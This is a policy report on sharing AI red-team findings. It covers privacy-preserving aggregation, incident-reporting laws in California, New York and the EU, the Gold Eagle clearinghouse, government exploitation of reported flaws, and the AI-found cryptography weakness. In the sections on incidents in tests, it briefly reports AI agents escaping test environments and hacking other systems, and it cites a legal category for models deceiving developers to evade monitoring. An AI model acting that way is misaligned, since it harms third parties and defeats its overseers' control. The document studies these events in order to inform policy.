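Noise with a scale of 50 changes the total by more than 35 about half the time, and by more than 150 one time in twenty. A true total of 60 could easily come out as 10 or 130, and would come out below zero about 15 percent of the time. This much noise would hide a newcomer's 15 findings, but readers would also learn little about the five developers.

Now suppose 500 deployers report 6,000 findings in total, with the same limit of 50 each. The noise scale is still 50, because it depends on the largest contribution and not on the size of the group, but 50 is less than 1 percent of this total. Each deployer gets the same protection as the developers did, and the published figure remains useful.

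Breaking the total down by type of attack makes each count less accurate relative to its size. If the exchange divides the 6,000 findings equally among 20 types, each type has 300, and noise with a scale of 50 is about 17 percent of that. Publishing repeatedly also weakens the protection, since each release reveals a little more. Four releases at ε = 1 can add up to ε = 4, or a factor of about 55. The exchange should therefore decide in advance how many figures it will publish.

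The five developers can't solve the problem by choosing a weaker privacy setting. With ε = 10, the noise scale falls to five and the total becomes readable, but the factor rises to about 22,000, which leaves almost no privacy guarantee. Lowering the limit on findings per developer would also reduce the noise, but a limit of ten would cap the total at 50, below the true total of 60.

A group of 500 deployers should publish noisy totals, broken down only into categories whose counts are large compared with the noise. A few large developers would do better to publish results under their own names, with the number of attempts and the model version. Some will refuse, but they could answer a yes-or-no question instead, such as whether anyone found a universal jailbreak in their main model that quarter, and publish a noisy count of the yes answers. Each developer can change that count by only one,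 so the noise scale at ε = 1 is one. If four out of six say yes, the published count will usually be between three and five. This would show whether a problem was widespread, though not how often each developer had it.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Differential privacy limits what readers can infer from a result, but it doesn't by itself stop the organization that collects the data from reading or leaking it. Financial companies face this problem because they keep their risks secret even though regulators need to know their combined risk. Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) developed ways for companies to combine secret numbers without giving them to a trusted third party.

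In a simplified version, three developers want to know how many findings they have in total. The first has 12 findings, adds that count to a secret random number, 731, and passes on 743. The second adds its nine findings and passes on 752. The third adds 20 and sends 772 back to the first, which subtracts 731 and announces a total of 41. The second and third developers never see anyone else's count.

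MIT's SCRAM project (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) uses encryption to do this more securely (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, *SCRAM*, 2020). Each participant fills in and encrypts a copy of the same spreadsheet, and SCRAM adds up the matching cells without decrypting them. According to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, every participant then has to unlock the result separately, so the operator can't read it alone.

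In the first calculation, six companies compared their defenses with a list of nearly 200 security measures and reported what failures had cost them. Three kinds of failure had each caused more than $1 million in total losses, according to MIT's *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. A security chief can use these totals to decide where to spend money first, without learning which companies had the losses.

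SCRAM later collected data from 84 municipalities. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) reports that they scored 96 out of 100 for adopting backups but only 44 for incident response. A state government could use such figures to choose what training to pay for.

Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, describe a calculation with 25 large companies that belonged to one information-sharing group. The companies rated themselves on 22 security measures and reported incidents that had cost more than $5,000 between January 2021 and June 2023. There were four incidents, with total losses of $580,000. That works out at 0.064 incidents per company per year and $145,000 per incident, or an expected annual loss of

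0.064 × $145,000 = $9,280 per company

Because the data was secret, the researchers could not check individual entries for mistakes or see how good a particular company's security had been when it lost money. To estimate how risk depends on security, they assumed that the company with the largest loss had security 30 percent below the group's average. It may have had excellent security and bad luck. The researchers could have checked this assumption if they had been able to see individual entries, though four incidents would still be too few for a reliable forecast.

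An AI exchange would face the same difficulty. If a developer reported no universal jailbreaks, nobody could tell whether its safeguards were strong, its testers were poor or it was lying. Verizon can at least question a partner about strange data. A secure calculation should therefore include testing hours as well as findings, and an auditor could check some participants' records on their own premises.

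### Exact answers still give things away

Even when encryption hides each participant's input, the result of the calculation can reveal it. In the example with three developers, the first and third can share their counts afterward and subtract their 12 and 20 findings from the total of 41 to learn that the second had nine.

Readers can similarly infer individual companies' losses from the results in *Mind the Gap*. Besides the total of $580,000, SCRAM revealed that two companies had each lost between $50,000 and $500,000 and a third between $5,000 and $50,000. The two larger losses therefore came to at least $530,000 together, and the largest was at least $265,000. Reynolds and colleagues themselves used subtraction to estimate it at about $450,000.

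Another participant could make a closer estimate. Suppose the second-largest loss was $80,000. The company that lost it can subtract that from the total, allow for the smallest loss, and conclude that the largest was between $450,000 and $495,000. If it has heard rumors of a serious attack on another member, it can probably guess which company that was. Reynolds and colleagues kept the group's name secret, which protects the companies from outsiders but not from each other.

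In *Advancing SCRAM*, MIT student Magrefty showed that SCRAM's totals reveal sensitive information about individual participants. Magrefty used linear programming, a method for finding the highest and lowest values that fit a set of facts. Existing privacy methods worked poorly on such small groups. Magrefty proposed combining similar values into clusters, or turning each number into yes-or-no questions that participants answer with some randomness.

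*Beyond Cryptography* (Pence, 2022) proposes "deniable privacy" as an alternative to differential privacy because SCRAM had few contributors and its users could tolerate little noise. The method aims for a better balance between accuracy and secrecy. These methods may make small-group statistics safer, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

The table compares the main options for an AI exchange.

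| Method | Who can read a contributor's numbers | What the published result can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Coded records, as in Verizon's report | The collector, usually without the victim's name | Little in a large group, much more in a small category |
| Encrypted calculation with exact totals | Only the contributor | One company's number, by subtraction |
| Differential privacy with a trusted collector | The collector | A limited amount, depending on ε |
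| Encrypted calculation that adds noise before decryption | Only the contributor | A limited amount, depending on ε |

The last option offers the most protection but is the hardest to build and check. Five hundred deployers that don't trust a common collector might find it worth the effort. The Frontier Model Forum's six members already exchange jailbreaks under an agreement, so they could let a trusted person add up their numbers. They would still need to decide what to publish, because the total of six companies' findings reveals just as much whether a computer or a person calculates it.

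## Reporting to governments

From January 2027, California must publish yearly statistics on serious AI incidents, drawn from reports that developers must file by law. Most of the sharing described so far is voluntary, so a company that fears a lawsuit can stay silent. A legal duty to report removes that option, but it also gives governments details of weaknesses that some of their own agencies might want to exploit.

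### Four laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final amendments, signed in March 2026, align it with the California law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

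The EU's AI Act places a reporting duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines for companies that sign it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 | September 2026 |
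| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incident" | "Serious incident" | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | First warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report later |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour case | New office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
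| Confidentiality | Exempt from state public-records requests | Modeled on California's law; DFS can add rules | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Onward sharing | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Modeled on California's law; DFS can add rules | National authorities | Response teams in other EU countries, sometimes after a delay |

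California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
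- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last kind requires no injury, but it doesn't count if the model did this in a test designed to provoke the behavior.

The EU's "serious incidents" include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of essential services, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the code, once a company learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a disruption of essential services, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm.

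New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the law a "marked departure" for this reason. The 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has occurred, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), so a slow internal investigation could erase much of the difference between the two deadlines.

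The reports can be short. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance, New York will ask for the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. None of these items requires an exact prompt or a client's name.

### Findings without an incident

A red-team finding on its own almost never triggers these laws. The bank in the running example isn't a frontier developer, its testing firm had permission, and nobody was harmed. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. If a criminal later used the same flaw against another company, a commercial maker of the tool library would have 24 hours to send a first warning. The act covers products, so it mostly doesn't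 apply to hosted AI models.

California and New York do not require developers to report even a universal jailbreak for biological weapons to state authorities until something much worse happens. One good reason is that developers receive many jailbreak reports, and a state office without AI engineers would struggle to sort them, as the CVE program's overloaded volunteers already do with software flaws. Another is that a company might test less if the law required it to report every discovery. But officials may not learn of a dangerous weakness until after someone has used it.

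Some findings can reach officials by other routes. A bill passed by the California Legislature requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Those assessments could include a red team's results. Companies that sign the EU code give the AI Office a report on each model's risks, and must update it if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, which might well happen if a red team finds a universal jailbreak.

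A less noticed part of the Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a legal duty to share a finding. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product, including an open-source one, must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, even if nobody has exploited the flaw. A company that sold an agent built on the bank's tool library would therefore have to tell the library's maintainers about the bug, even if it told no government. This duty seems better designed than a general one to notify officials, because the details go to the people who can fix the flaw.

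### Incidents in tests

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much the definitions leave out. No one died or was injured, so the breach didn't meet California's test for a loss of control. It could have qualified under the deception category if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and the deception showed a higher catastrophic risk. The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day reporting deadline, fits the event much better.

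European officials may soon have to decide whether the AI Act covers tests of AI agents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to such tests, The Next Web reported in October (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*).

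If those lawyers are right, a developer could owe the Commission a report when a customer's agent attacks someone, but not when its own unreleased model does. That distinction would be hard to defend, since the victim suffers the same damage. The investigations could also discourage other companies from disclosing their failures, because regulators are pursuing two developers that published accounts of their own. The Commission could reduce this effect by lowering fines for companies that disclose failures promptly.

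### What Californians will be able to read

The California Public Records Act lets anyone, including journalists and competitors, request documents from state agencies. Developers' incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt, as are reports from employees who raise concerns under the state's AI law.

The exemption has limits. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies. Under the California Legislature's text, they must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's own cybersecurity. That wording doesn't forbid the transfer. Once a federal agency has a copy, federal public-records law governs it, with its own exemptions. The state exemption also doesn't stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy.

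Members of the public can report incidents too, so a testing firm could use the same channel. It would still need its client's consent if its contract requires secrecy.

From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because incidents are defined so narrowly, the first reports may contain very few cases, which would make them hard to anonymize. If one developer's model had caused a death, newspapers would probably have named the company already. The office could publish more about causes, such as a failed alarm or a missing network block, and less about the companies and models. These details would help other developers more than a count of two or three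 incidents.

### Gold Eagle, auditors and a bill

The US federal government relies on voluntary reporting. Section 2(d) of President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2, 2026) required the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. According to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the clearinghouse would work with AI companies and operators of essential services to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and set priorities for fixing them.

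The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14 and said it had already begun taking in flaws "from across industries and sectors" (Inside Privacy, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*). Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order them, and at the launch officials had not explained how they would protect sensitive data or who would run the clearinghouse from day to day (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). In August, CISA and the Treasury introduced a reporting tool that spots duplicate reports and helps check them (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026).

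By September 3 the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War were managing Gold Eagle together, according to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Gold Eagle discloses flaws through VINCE, the Carnegie Mellon platform that CISA uses for coordinated disclosure. In June *Policy Pulse* warned that a clearinghouse might "quietly compete" with existing disclosure channels. Using VINCE makes that less likely, and CISA tells people to keep submitting ordinary reports directly to VINCE.

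Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide which flaws to fix first. Organizations need that help because AI now finds so many flaws. But Gold Eagle does little for red-teamers who find jailbreaks, because it deals with flaws in ordinary software. The 2015 information-sharing act, the main legal protection for companies that take part, could also lapse again on December 11.

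A bill in Congress would come closer to filling the gap for AI flaws. In May 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, a package of more than 20 earlier proposals. One of them, from Representative Deborah Ross, would direct NIST to add AI systems to its National Vulnerability Database and work with CISA to set up a federal process for reporting AI vulnerabilities, according to *Policy Pulse*. If NIST kept the CVE program's definition of a vulnerability, the database would still exclude most jailbreaks.

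The government also hopes to learn more through outside auditors. On September 29, AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

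An auditor with access to a developer's records could check how many serious jailbreaks were reported to the developer, how fast it fixed them and whether it warned other affected companies. The auditor could then publish the results without including any prompts. No reporting law requires this. Since the developer pays the auditor, the standards would need to guarantee the auditor's right to publish, much as METR negotiated the right to tell readers what Anthropic had removed.

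### When the recipient also attacks

Many governments both defend computer systems and break into them. An intelligence agency that learns of an unfixed flaw can exploit it until the maker releases a fix and users install it. Sending a finding to a government could therefore enable an attack.

China's rules are the most worrying example. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules also restrict researchers from publishing details before the flaw is fixed, and from sending unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the product's maker.

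Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 said that Chinese state hackers had used more previously unknown flaws over the past year, and linked the increase to the new rules. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, traced how reports can travel from the ministry to organizations that work with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. Neither follows a reported flaw through to an attack. Microsoft's argument rests on timing, and Chinese hackers may simply have become better at finding flaws. Together, they still show that China's spies probably have access to the reports and a strong reason to use them.

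In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, and first reported it to the volunteers who maintained the software, as is normal in coordinated disclosure. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

China's rules can also affect foreign testers. If a company that does business in China made the bank's tool library, a report from the bank's testing firm could start the company's 48-hour deadline for reporting to the ministry. The testing firm could first send a short message without a working example, then supply the rest once the company was ready to write a fix. This would shorten the time in which the ministry had a usable attack and customers had no protection.

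US agencies also keep some flaws secret. They decide which ones through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh a flaw's value for spying against the danger of leaving it unfixed. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017, and the National Security Council oversees the process, according to Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. In its first public figures, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. It did not say how many it had withheld, so outsiders cannot tell how often it chose secrecy.

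Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He cites a 2014 Bloomberg report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed passwords and encryption keys on many websites, and had exploited it. The agency denied this.

Supporters of reporting to governments can answer part of this objection. The American AI laws and the EU's AI Act mainly require a description of an incident, which gives a spy agency little it could use. CISA says that the equities process doesn't apply to flaws that people report to it for coordinated disclosure. Officials can also warn operators of power stations or hospitals whom a finder couldn't identify. *Taking Stock*'s estimates of how often people rediscover software flaws suggest that an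 intelligence agency will sometimes already know about a reported flaw, in which case the report helps only defenders.

The Cyber Resilience Act is harder to defend in this way because it gives governments technical details, often before a fix exists. In October 2023, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that officials could misuse the reports for spying and that hackers could steal them. The final law covers only flaws that are already being exploited, so at least one attacker already knows about them. The response team that first receives a report may also, for security reasons, delay sharing it with other countries. These limits help, but a second attacker can still do a lot of harm with a flaw that only one group was using.

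CISA's promise is also less reassuring now that the Department of War, which includes the NSA, helps manage Gold Eagle. The government could resolve this by publishing a rule that no agency may use a flaw submitted to Gold Eagle for attacks. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the same tension between attack and defense in both the United States and China, and calls for coordinating disclosure nationally and internationally. Companies would have more reason to take part if they knew where their reports would end up.

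Besides spying, a developer may fear open government action, since the order that took Fable 5 offline in June followed a private report to officials.

### The cryptography statement

In early December 2026, two AI developers and the US government tried to warn the public about a weakness without revealing what it was. AI models had found it in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps internet messages and payments secret. Although the flaw was not in AI itself, this is the clearest recent case of companies telling a government first and publishing little more than the flaw's existence.

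In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| "In recent months" | US government | The weaknesses, from the companies |
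| By December 2 | Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | A briefing, which its chief executive could not discuss in detail |
| December 2 | The public | AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use |
| By December 3 | The UK's NCSC | The discovery, from the US through classified channels |
| December 3 | The public | The NCSC's confirmation that the discovery was new and valid |
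| December 5 | The public | Anthropic and OpenAI had found the weaknesses, which lie in the underlying mathematics |

The companies withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They didn't say whether they had found the same weakness. They said the remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind that is based on different mathematics and designed to resist future quantum computers. Both plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

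Telling a government first made more sense here than for most red-team findings, because no single maker can repair an algorithm used across the internet, and replacing it takes years. CERT/CC also allows itself a longer embargo when a fix requires changing a technical standard. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, the weakness resembles the building's master key more than an ordinary software bug, so publishing the method would have been reckless.

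### Confirmation and confusion

On December 2 the NSA urged owners of systems that hold classified information to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It called the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, a "significant threat", according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). On the same day the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office jointly said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

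Both statements can be true. Adversaries can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have a practical attack, so a weakness can endanger long-lived secrets without putting bank accounts at immediate risk. But the agencies didn't explain this clearly, so readers had to reconcile the statements themselves.

The NCSC provided the best independent confirmation. "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on December 3. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for moving the most important systems. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, issued one short statement the same day. Soghoian notes that the statement named no algorithms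 and seemed to deal only with a different set of results.

On November 30 Anthropic published papers on a theoretical attack on lattice problems, which the new post-quantum standards are based on. Because the papers were public, outside cryptographers could examine them, and they soon concluded that the attack posed no threat to systems in use. But many people confused the published results with the secret ones. The NCSC told journalists on December 3 that the two were unrelated, and the joint statement confirmed this two days later.

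### What people worked out for themselves

The NSA's advice on what to use instead revealed a good deal about the flaw. On December 2, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared the advice with the agency's earlier guidance. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), he inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common form of encryption, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thought two older alternatives might be safe for now. A fix can therefore reveal a flaw even when everyone who knows the details keeps quiet.

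Others relied on private hints. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told people to assume that RSA, another widely used system, was affected as well as elliptic curves. He later advised them only to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him a common 256-bit curve was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Cook (2026) observed in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that the rumors had gone from vague to specific by December 5.

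Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspected that the NSA had known of the weakness for years and was admitting it only because AI could now find it. Wang's evidence is that a 2015 NSA list left out the 256-bit curves, which is suggestive but could have innocent explanations. Whitehouse called the discovery new, though he had learned of it from the NSA. Soghoian left the question open but pointed out that an earlier warning would have allowed a cheaper and calmer transition.

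Investors reacted before they knew what was affected. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove who owns a coin, fell to a two-year low by December 3 (Constantin, 2026, in *Prince*). That day someone emptied four wallets that held 50 coins each and had been untouched for almost 17 years, and sent the coins to better-protected addresses, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. Shares in cybersecurity companies soared (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). The joint statement calmed the market only briefly. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the statement appeared, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon (The Rupture Brief, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*).

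### What more they could have said

Keeping the method secret was sensible, and there is no public sign that it has leaked. There was less reason to hide the names of the algorithms. With the names, engineers would have known what to replace first, and RSA users might have been spared some worry if RSA is safe, as the Financial Times reported. But a rival laboratory with a strong model gains a lot from knowing exactly where to search. Even if it learns only that a weakness exists, it knows that a search can succeed, so sharing the first level of detail is riskier here than for most red-team findings.

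The companies seem to take that danger seriously. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's research chief had told staff days earlier to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. In the joint statement, the companies defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time. The two positions are compatible if only a small, well-guarded team does the testing.

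The agencies could more easily have improved the timing of their warning. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. If the agencies had held their warning until the companies' statement was ready, the public would have learned at once that the weaknesses were mathematical, that the lattice papers were unrelated and that the new standards were safe. Waiting would have been risky because reporters were already close to the story, but the agencies could have prepared a joint text in case the story leaked.

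The government could also let a few of the independent cryptographers who know the details publish an agreed judgment of how urgent the problem is for banks, websites and ordinary users, without naming the method. Soghoian understands that these cryptographers have promised secrecy and fear losing access if they speak. Outsiders would still have to trust them, but would no longer have to judge the urgency from a chief executive's posts or the price of bitcoin.
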